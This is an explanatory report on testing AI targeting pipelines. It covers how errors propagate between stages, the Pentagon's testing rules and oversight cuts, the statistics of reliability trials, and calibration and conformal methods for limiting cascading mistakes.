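| Model behind the agents | Success, oracle | Success, cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 75.5% | 62.0% |
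| Gemini-3.1-Lite | 59.5% | 42.5% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the chain failed 34.5% of the time, and the last agent still failed 21.5% of the time when all its inputs were correct. Perfecting the earlier agents would therefore lower the failure rate by at most 13 percentage points, and any further reduction would require improving the last agent.

GPT-4o-mini's relative drop of 17% is much smaller than the 40% to 48% in the drone-video study of road junctions, perhaps partly because the later fibre agents also saw the original images. They could sometimes notice an earlier mistake, much as a reviewer can by reopening the video.

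The benchmark also includes a "cascade rate", which is how often the last agent got the direction wrong after the first had misidentified the fibre. For GPT-4o-mini this was 68.5%, compared with 26.5% when the first agent was right. Some of this difference probably comes from fibres that are hard for both agents rather than from propagation, just as some vehicles are hard for both a detector and a classifier. The oracle run is better evidence of propagation because it uses the same fibres and changes only the input.

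The published figures are also not fully consistent. The cascade figures imply that GPT-4o-mini chose the right direction about 44% of the time, yet its success rate was 65.5% on a measure that requires the right direction. The two measures must count direction differently, so the 13-point gap is only a rough estimate. All three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### People standing in for better models

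An oracle run needs correct answers prepared in advance. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) instead paid people to correct each stage's output as the system produced it, to find out which part of the system was most worth improving.

The system wrote captions for photographs in three stages. A detector chose words, such as "dog" or "running", from a vocabulary of 1,000 to describe the photograph. A language model then wrote 500 possible captions from those words without access to the photograph. A reranker compared the captions with the photograph and picked the best match. The reranker is the closest equivalent to prioritization in a targeting pipeline.

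The researchers took 1,000 photographs and hired workers through an online marketplace. The workers scored the original captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its scores were 4 or 5. Other tasks asked workers to correct a stage:

- For the detector, they added missing words and removed wrong ones.
- For the language model, they marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and the system dropped those.
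- For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions.

The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining stages and had workers score the new captions. When they corrected several stages, they went in order, so people correcting the reranker saw captions that already reflected earlier corrections.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
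| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, everything | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had assumed was the best place to start. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so the corrections were slightly more effective together.

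Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, although the detector's list had become more accurate. The drop was only seven photographs in 1,000, so it could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that word, the language model apparently gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and described a person instead. This resembles the self-defeating improvements in the self-driving experiment, except that here nobody had retrained the later stages.

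The corrections weren't equally powerful, so the comparison between stages isn't entirely fair. Workers could delete the language model's bad captions but couldn't write better ones, so the gain of 1.5 points doesn't measure what a perfect language model would achieve. For the reranker, workers picked the captions they liked, and other workers then scored those choices. That correction was bound to do well for the 80.8% of photographs whose top ten captions included a good one. The combined figure could exceed 80.8% because correcting the earlier stages produced better captions to choose from.

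Some failures had more than one source. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three might have prevented the mistake. An investigator who stops at the earliest wrong output would attribute the mistake to the detector, even though its low score had marked the detection as uncertain.

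The complete set of corrections cost $1,850. Analysts with security clearances cost more than online workers, but a similar exercise on 1,000 recorded scenes should still be affordable for a military program. The method works only if people can read what passes between the stages. An analyst can redraw a box or change a label, but can't correct a list of several hundred numbers that a detector passes to a classifier.

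Engineers can also compare different algorithms for a step, without correcting any intermediate output. In *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019) measured how much worse an image-classification pipeline gets when one step's algorithm is picked at random and everything else is as good as possible. Suppose a pipeline's final error is 10%, 14% or 18%, depending on which of three detectors it uses. The average is 14%, 4 points worse than the best, so the detection step's contribution is 4 points. This measures how much the choice of detector matters, not how much of the final error comes from detection. If all three detectors missed the same half of the launchers, the contribution would be zero.

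### Putting errors in on purpose

In error injection, engineers deliberately corrupt one stage's output and check how the later stages' results change. For a targeting pipeline, they could delete one box in ten, move every box two metres to the left or swap the identity numbers of two trucks. If the final list barely changes, the later stages can tolerate that kind of error. Engineers don't have to wait for a rare fault, and they know exactly where each error began. Like interface tests, error injection covers only the errors they choose to test.

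Pan and colleagues injected errors into a simulated self-driving car. The parts of its software exchange data as messages, so the researchers could intercept a message, corrupt it and send it on. To imitate bad weather, they made the two object detectors fail with these probabilities, based on published findings from real-world tests:

| Weather | Camera detector | Laser detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
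| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

They then recorded errors in the next stage, which works out where objects are on the road. Each run lasted 200 seconds. In some runs the bad weather continued throughout, and in others it came and went.

The log of a real car lists errors and their times, but not their causes. Pan and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates the causes from the timing. A stage's error rate at time t is

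λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σⱼ α · exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ⁰ is the rate at which the stage makes primary errors, and the sum runs over earlier errors in the previous stage, at times tⱼ. Each of those errors raises the stage's error rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. If the previous stage has several modules, each has its own α and β.

Suppose λ⁰ is 0.1 errors per second, α is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Two seconds after a detector error, the propagated part of the rate is 0.4 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.15, so the total rate is about 0.25. A position error at that moment has about a 60% chance of being propagated. After ten seconds, the chance is about 3%.

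The model uses timing to identify propagation, so it can misclassify coincidental errors as propagated ones. If a decoy causes an error in the detector and then separately causes one in the next stage, the second error looks as though it came from the first. The model also assumes that errors come only from the stage immediately before, and that parallel detectors fail independently in a given kind of weather. Decoys that work on both a camera and a laser scanner would violate the independence assumption.

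Pan and colleagues fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. Its predictions had the lowest average error in all seven test conditions. But when the weather was constant, three standard reliability models did about as well, because the errors occurred at a steady rate. Pan's model was clearly better only when the faults were intermittent.

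Even that comparison put the standard models at a disadvantage. In the intermittent runs, faults were active for 80 of the first 180 seconds and for all of the last 20. A model that assumes a constant rate would average the good and bad periods and predict too few errors at the end. Allowing for changing weather might have closed part of the gap, even without modeling propagation. All the evidence also comes from simulation, and Pan and colleagues list real-world data as future work.

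In a numerical test in the same paper, the researchers saved computing time by splitting a log into windows and looking for causes only within each window. When the windows were very short, the estimated strength of propagation fell from its true value of 0.3 to 0.25, and the estimated rate of primary errors rose from 0.5 to 0.53. Likewise, an accident investigator who has only the last few seconds of a targeting log will tend to blame the later stages for errors that began earlier.

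### What do the Pentagon's rules require?

The most relevant rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems and took effect on December 9, 2024. It addresses the central problem with component scores by requiring testers to evaluate models "as integrated with other AI models". Testing a model alone is optional, but test plans must consider each model as well as the "combined outcomes".

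Testers also need test data that the developers never see. The data has to include unfamiliar examples and account for wrong inputs, so it could show how well a classifier performs when the detector gives it inaccurate bounding boxes. Test plans must cover monitoring after the system enters service and identify changes, such as a new sensor, that could require more testing.

The manual leaves three large gaps for a targeting pipeline:

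- It prescribes no method for tracing an error from one model to another. A program could probably comply by reporting a score for each model and one for the whole system, without finding out why the two disagree.
- It sets no pass mark. Each program defines the performance its models must reach.
- It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It therefore doesn't cover the language model that Central Command reportedly used inside Maven to generate and rank targets.

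The manual was probably still in force in late 2026. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still listed it among its current policies in March, according to its *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, and no replacement is public.

Much of the more detailed advice is optional. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set the department's requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and a second Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers autonomous systems. The Pentagon's AI office also has a guidance framework for testing a model once it is part of a larger system.

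This guidance followed a 2023 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The review found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems.

Safety standards start from the possible harm rather than the model. Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, engineers list hazards, rate each by severity and probability, and analyze how the parts of a system interact. Contractors must follow the standard when their contract includes it. The method suits a pipeline well in principle, but engineers need to know the probability of a hazard such as a bus ending up on the target list, and they can't get that from component scores.

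ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that cause harm without breaking down. The Tempe car is an example, since no sensor or system reported a failure. A targeting pipeline that labels a water tanker as a launcher may also be working as designed. But the standard doesn't cover weapons, so a military program would follow it by choice.

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress used the 2026 defense act to require the Pentagon, by June 2026, to set up a team to assess AI models. A department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures is due by June 2027.

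### Who checks the tests?

The Pentagon's operational test office, known as DOT&E, independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, less than six months after the AI testing manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, and that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Of the original 126 posts, 106 were filled.

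*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined the results. Its breakdown by team starts from 89 posts instead of 126, but it also shows the number falling to 30, then partly recovering to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Staff told the auditors that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The staff thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

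The office lost influence as well as staff. The senior civilians who left had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs, according to a GAO finding quoted by Senator Warren's office (2026).

GAO looked at weapons in general, so the effect on AI pipelines is an inference, but pipelines are probably among the harder systems to oversee with fewer specialists. A radar expert might not notice that a vendor measured its classifier on hand-cropped images. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report also identifies gaps in the test ranges' ability to test long-range kill chains that depend on networks.

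The office also gives many new systems little attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route. Staff at the office worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. The AI testing manual applies on every route, but without oversight, an independent check of whether a program followed it is less likely.

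A separate Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

GAO and Congress, however, have pushed to improve or protect testing. GAO has made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's test policies, including testing in repeated rounds and involving testers while a program is still planning its purchases. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and partly accepted five. The 2026 defense act bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

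In August 2026 the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Even if testers have done an oracle run on Maven, the result is now less likely to become public.

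## How many trials would show that a pipeline is reliable enough?

Suppose a commander wants a pipeline that misses fewer than 1% of launchers, and it finds all ten that testers show it. This is weak evidence, because a pipeline that misses 10% of launchers would still find ten in a row about a third of the time.

To work out how many successes would be enough, let p be the chance that the pipeline fails on a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly want an unacceptable pipeline to have at most a 5% chance of passing, which means

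(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 support a rate below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude too much from not yet having had a disastrous complication.

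The 95% describes the test, not any particular pipeline. If twenty vendors each submitted a pipeline that fails 1% of the time, about one would pass.

A failure doesn't have to end the test, provided the testers decide in advance how many to allow:

| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
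| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

Allowing no failures keeps the test short but can reject systems that are reliable enough. A pipeline that misses 0.5% of launchers meets the commander's requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss.

A chain with 90% recall, like the one in the survey example, would fail all of these tests. Testers can still measure its recall, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the chain misses 10 of 100 launchers, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

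### What counts as one trial?

Trials support a claim about reliability only for targets like the ones tested. Lincoln Laboratory's radar system found all of the 177 uncamouflaged vehicles in its test, which by the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 1.7%. But the team had tuned the system on those same vehicles, and it missed 30% of the camouflaged ones.

The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of conditions. A pipeline that misses 2% of launchers in clear weather and 30% in snow misses about 5% overall where it snows one day in ten, and 16% where it snows half the days.

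Trials also have to be independent, so frames from the same video can't each count as a trial. A drone that films one launcher for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second collects 3,000 frames, all of the same vehicle in the same light. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, those frames are equivalent to about 1.25 independent trials by the earlier formula for correlated errors. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to only about 97.

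In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by the software as a trial, rather than each camera sample. They add that successive decisions are often linked too, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation.

Misses and false alarms need separate counts. Suppose a pipeline handles 3,000 vehicles without an error, and 60 of them are launchers. Only those 60 could have produced a miss, so the miss rate could still be almost 5%, even though the vendor can truthfully report 3,000 trials without a failure. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

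A perfect record can also go on for too long. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if assessors have any doubt about independence, more failure-free testing can eventually *lower* their confidence. An invented example shows how. Before the test, the assessors consider three possibilities:

- The pipeline misses 0.1% of launchers (70% likely).
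- It misses 5%, and the trials are independent (20%).
- It misses 5%, but the trials are so alike that it passes all of them or fails all of them (10%).

They then update these probabilities as the successes accumulate:

| Successes in a row | Probability that the pipeline misses only 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 27% |

The first hundred successes nearly rule out the second possibility. After that, a perfect record starts to look suspicious, because even the good pipeline should have missed about three launchers in 3,000. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy, or that the scoring may overlook failures. In some of their scenarios, a few failures justify more confidence than no failures would. The effect disappears if the software might be free of faults, as a simple reactor shutdown system might be, but nobody expects an image classifier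 to be fault-free.

### How do testers choose among 720 combinations?

An average over all conditions can hide a high miss rate in one of them. If 5% of the 299 trials take place in fog, that is about 15 trials, and 15 successes can't rule out a miss rate of 18% in fog.

Suppose the commander wants the 1% limit to hold in every combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensors, five target types and three levels of deception (none, a net or a decoy) make 720 combinations. At 299 trials each, the test needs about 215,000 launchers. Splitting "snow" into light and heavy would add about 54,000 more.

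Combinatorial testing requires fewer trials than running every combination of settings. Testers choose scenes so that every *pair* of settings, such as snow with a decoy or radar in a city, appears at least once. The five conditions here produce 143 pairs. Each scene contains ten of them, and a well-chosen set of 20 scenes covers them all.

According to NIST, the US standards agency, most software failures involve one or two conditions, and it has not seen one that involved more than six. Testing pairs of conditions therefore finds many faults, but not all. NIST's *coverage examples* include a set of tests for spacecraft control software that covered 94% of pairs but only 54% of five-way combinations.

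Coverage can also help predict where a model will struggle. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an aircraft classifier that was trained on images of Southern California and did worse in the north. A classifier trained on the northern images, which covered more of the other region's pairs, did not get worse in the south.

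They also describe how to find out which conditions belong on the list, by retraining a model without images of a given combination of conditions and checking whether it does worse on images that contain it. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. Dropping a condition with three settings would cut 720 combinations to 240.

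Testers calculate coverage from the list of scenes, so it is 100% even if the pipeline fails all 20, and it can't be used to estimate reliability. The list also isn't a random sample of the scenes the pipeline will encounter, since a decoy in fog gets as much weight as a bare launcher on a clear day. Even if it were, 20 successes in 20 trials would only support a failure rate below about 14%.

Trained models are also harder to test than ordinary software, in which a faulty combination of inputs often fails every time, so one test exposes it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a trained model's behavior depends on how often a combination appeared in its training data, which simple coverage doesn't measure. A detector might find one launcher under a net in the snow and miss another in the same conditions. A program therefore needs both tests that search for weak spots and tests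 that sample at random from expected use.

### Can component tests stand in?

Component trials are much faster than flight trials because testers can run a classifier on thousands of stored images in minutes. Suppose they establish separately, with 95% confidence, that each of five stages meets its requirement. Each of the five conclusions has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case, no two of these errors ever occur together, so the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong could be as high as 25%, and the guaranteed confidence that all five are right is only 75%.

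The testers could raise the overall confidence to 95% by using 99% confidence for each stage. To keep the total loss below 1%, they would also have to show that each stage loses less than 0.2%. That takes 2,301 trials per stage without a failure, or about 11,500 in total. End-to-end testing needs only 299 because each trial tests all five stages at once.

Even 11,500 component trials would not test the interfaces between stages. Each stage could pass all its trials even if the camera's clock ran half a second behind the radar's. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a related objection in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Calculating a system's reliability from its parts usually assumes that the parts interact as the designer planned, so it leaves out failures that the designer didn't foresee.

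Bayesian methods can combine both kinds of evidence. The analyst assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. Suppose each of the five stages has passed 2,000 component trials without a failure. If the analyst began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the expected rate is now about 0.05% per stage, or 0.25% for the chain. In the simplest model, this evidence counts about as much as 2,000 end-to-end trials with five failures.

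The testers then run the whole chain on 100 launchers, and it misses three. The model adds these to the earlier evidence and gets eight failures in 2,100 trials, a rate of about 0.4%. But the chain missed 3% of the launchers in this test. If its true loss rate were 0.25%, it would miss three or more out of 100 only about 0.2% of the time.

The estimate depends on the assumption that each stage fails as rarely on the previous stage's output as it did in its own test. If the analyst adds a sixth source of loss, for interfaces and propagated errors, and starts by treating every value of it as equally likely, the same test results give an estimate of about 4% instead of 0.4%. Component data can't show whether the assumption holds. A buyer who sees a combined figure should ask what the analyst assumed about losses between stages and how many end-to-end trials the figure is based on.

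The analyst also assumed that the five stages' failure rates are unrelated. If all the component images came from the same sunny test range, all five estimated rates could be too low.

### When is the required failure rate too low to test?

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considered systems such as flight controls, which were usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight. At one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testers would have to run one copy of the system for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten this enough, because the remaining faults show up less often and take longer to find.

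Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if engineers begin with no knowledge of a system and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the same length of time again. Engineers would need to have already seen a billion hours of safe operation to expect a billion more. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a vendor's last nine systems all met their targets, a similar calculation gives the tenth a 91% chance of meeting its target.

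These limits don't excuse a targeting program from measuring failure rates of 1% or 0.1%. The 0.1% rate requires about 3,000 trials, which is about nine days of targets at the pace of the Iran campaign. The limits would matter for a much stricter standard, such as no more than one civilian building struck by mistake per 100,000 targets. Showing that a pipeline meets that standard would take about 300,000 trials, or almost two and a half years of targets at the same pace.

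One reply is that computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their review of the debate after 20 years, that this makes more testing feasible. But they say the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of judging results. A simulator could generate 3,000 launchers overnight, but if its snow doesn't look like real snow, the rule of three supports only a claim about simulated snow. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

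Staged fielding is a more modest approach. Each period of safe use justifies a somewhat larger next step. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a pipeline with 1,000 successes and no failures has about a 91% chance of completing the next 100 trials without a failure. A commander could allow those 100, check the results and then allow a few more. This keeps the early risk small, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that the failure rate is low. In targeting, errors in the early trials could also get people killed unless the pipeline ran alongside analysts without influencing strikes.

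Operational monitoring adds more trials after the pipeline is fielded. Its big advantage is that the conditions are real, but it works only if the pipeline stays the same for long enough and someone finds out which outputs were right.

### What happens to the evidence after an update?

If a pipeline passes 2,995 trials and a supplier then replaces the detector, those trials tested a different system. The update may well be an improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The update also weakens the evidence for the unchanged later stages, because they depend on the detector's output.

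Updates could easily arrive faster than testers can replace the evidence lost with each one. If each of Maven's 21 known suppliers changed its model twice a year, the system would change about every nine days.

The old trials may still be useful evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much they should count when assessors have good but uncertain reasons to think that the new situation is no worse. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessors are 90% confident that summer is at least as safe. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer scenarios without one.

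That example keeps the software fixed, with updates left for future work. It may also be too optimistic for war, because summer doesn't change in response to the car, while an enemy who learns what a detector misses will produce more of it. Evidence from last month can therefore become less useful even if the models haven't changed.

Testers can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same recorded footage. If the final outputs match on 2,950 of 3,000 recorded trials, testers only have to judge the other 50. This doesn't work if the developers used the same footage to build the update, and it can't show how the new version handles a decoy that isn't in the recordings.

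### Why is it hard to know who was right?

Every method so far requires someone to know the correct answer, but a self-driving car's own actions can hide it. Salako and Muhammad note that if a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers' behavior.

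A strike may create a similar problem by destroying the evidence. Video can show that a truck burned without showing whether it carried rockets or pipes. If the analysts who assess the strike rely on the same database that was used to put the truck on the list, they may repeat the error. Lanus and Freeman observe that when a model is needed, often no other system can label the same data correctly.

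Unknown outcomes can make a failure rate almost meaningless. Suppose an armed force carries out 1,000 strikes, and investigators establish the truth about 400 of them and find four mistakes. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all the other strikes were correct, to 60%, if all of them were wrong. If the 400 are typical, the rate is 1%, but investigators may have looked mostly at strikes that drew complaints or at sites that their own troops later captured.

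Wrong verdicts also limit what a test can show. If investigators misjudge one case in 100, a perfect pipeline will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 trials, and running more trials will not support a claim that its failure rate is 0.1%.

An armed force could avoid part of the problem by choosing at random, before any strikes take place, which nominations to investigate fully. The sample would have to include nominations that reviewers rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn how many of those were launchers.

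## Which designs keep errors from spreading?

Engineers can also design a pipeline so that a mistake at one stage does less damage at the next. Some designs pass more information from stage to stage. Others block doubtful cases, but they can also block real launchers that look doubtful.

### Sending more than the top label

Suppose a classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.55 for launcher and 0.45 for cargo truck. If the scores are accurate, about 45 of every 100 such vehicles are trucks. But if the classifier sends only its top label, the next stage receives all 100 labeled as launchers.

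A radar then picks up a return from the vehicle that is three times as likely from a cargo truck as from a launcher. How much this changes the result depends on what the classifier sent:

| What the next stage receives | Chance of a launcher before the radar | After the radar |
|---|---|---|
| "Launcher", treated as a fact | 100% | 100% |
| "Launcher", discounted for a classifier that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 75% |
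| Both scores | 55% | 29% |

Software that treats the label as a fact can't use radar data to revise it. Discounting the label by the classifier's average accuracy helps, but not enough for this vehicle, whose classification was much less certain than average.

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes HAICU, a system from driving research that feeds class probabilities into the software that predicts where an object will go. This improved the predictions when the object's label was uncertain. In the Tempe crash, each change of label made the software discard the woman's earlier positions. Software that used gradually changing probabilities would have had no sudden change of label to make it discard them.

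Later stages can still turn probabilities into false certainty. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) multiplies the class probabilities from successive video frames, which assumes that the frames are independent given the animal's true class. If every frame gave the vehicle a 55% probability of being a launcher and 45% of being the alternative, one second of video at 30 frames a second would raise the launcher probability to 99.8%.

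Passing on a bad confidence score also does not correct it. *COVTrack++* (2026) warns that simply carrying confidence from frame to frame can add errors, especially for unfamiliar kinds of object. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) passes on a range of possible positions instead of a single point, but it estimates that range from the size of the detection box and the detector's confidence, which the paper acknowledges is only a rough cue.

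Keeping every alternative also takes a lot of computation. If two trucks could have swapped places at each of ten crossings, there are 1,024 possible histories. The tracker has to drop the unlikely ones, and sometimes the true history will be among them.

### Calibrating the scores

The 55/45 calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. Engineers usually calibrate a classifier with temperature scaling. A network gives each label a raw number and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant before the conversion. Engineers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled examples. If the raw numbers are 3 for launcher and 1 for truck, the network reports 88% for launcher. Dividing by 2 lowers this to 73%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

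More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, can fit any rising curve between scores and accuracy, but they generally need more examples.

Temperature scaling works well when conditions stay the same. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.2 percentage points to 1.1 for one network that classifies small photographs.

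Detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) explains that a detector's confidence also reflects how well the box fits and how much of the image is background. Most detectors also score each label separately, so the scores needn't add up to one. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) calibrates the scores, adds a probability that nothing is there, and rescales the total to one. If the calibrated scores are 0.55 for launcher, 0.45 for truck and 0.10 for bus, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.22. Rescaling gives launcher a probability of 42% and "nothing there" 17%.

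Calibration often fails when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated cloud or other damage. On two of the datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for clean images. Under the heaviest cloud, it rose to 25 points for models pretrained on ordinary photographs and 44 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, which had become more overconfident.

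Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several models fixed this. A third method roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Buyers would have had little warning, because Lehmann and colleagues found that none of 152 papers on such models reported a calibration measure.

Engineers can recalibrate a model with labelled examples from the new conditions, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this is difficult without such labels. In a war, the labels may not be available until the weather or camouflage has changed again.

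### Letting a model decline to answer

When no label is reliable enough, the model can send the object to a person or request another look. The simplest rule compares the harm of a wrong label with that of a review. If a wrong label is 20 times as harmful, the software should label an object automatically only when the chance of error is below 5%. The 55/45 vehicle would go to a reviewer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Optimizing machine learning decisions with prediction uncertainty* describes a project that combined uncertainty with the consequences of different errors in this way, including to decide whether the model should make a prediction at all.

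A separate check can test whether an input resembles anything in the training data. The defense vendor Sightline Intelligence told Unmanned Systems Technology that its software rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing them into a category. Such a check might keep a system from classifying a water tanker as a launcher. Sightline says this reduces false classifications and improves operators' trust, but the account includes no figures.

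Having a model decline to answer when its confidence is low works badly if the model is confident and wrong. Under the heaviest cloud, the models Lehmann tested averaged only 15% accuracy, yet nearly all their answers passed a rule that rejected low-confidence ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier and doesn't require calibrated scores. For a 10% error rate, the steps are:

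1. Collect 99 labelled vehicles that the classifier hasn't trained on.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the true label from one. A high result means a bad answer.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.60.
4. For each new vehicle, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The vehicle with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, "launcher" and "cargo truck". A vehicle with scores of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 gets no label. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) treats the lack of a label as a sign that the object may belong to no known class.

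The guarantee assumes that the new vehicle is the same sort of case as the other 99. Its result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases wouldn't change their joint probability. New camouflage or a move from summer to winter breaks the assumption.

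The 90% is also an average over all vehicles, so it can hide a complete failure on rare launchers, just as accuracy can. Engineers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough labelled launchers. Separate calibration still doesn't guarantee 90% for launchers under nets, or for the top 50 objects on a ranked list, where errors that raised an object's score are more common.

The chosen error rate doesn't determine the reviewers' workload either. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of checks on ID-style photographs, notes that the rate controls how often the prediction set contains the right answer, not how many photos are sent back for a retake. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) therefore uses one threshold to build the set and another to decide when to abstain.

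### Guarantees for several stages

As with recall, if each of three stages has a 90% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole chain could be as low as 70%. Limiting each stage's error rate to 3.3% restores the chain's guarantee to 90%. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes a less wasteful method, which takes the worst of the three stages' results for each labelled case and uses those to set a single threshold.

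Kotte tested this on software that finds and identifies names in text. Calibrating the stages separately gave 86.5% for the whole chain, below the 90% target, while the joint method gave 96.4%. But Kotte scored each stage by its confidence in its own answer, not by whether the answer was right, so the results are little evidence of how often the pipeline would be correct. The theorem is still sound for scores that use the true answers.

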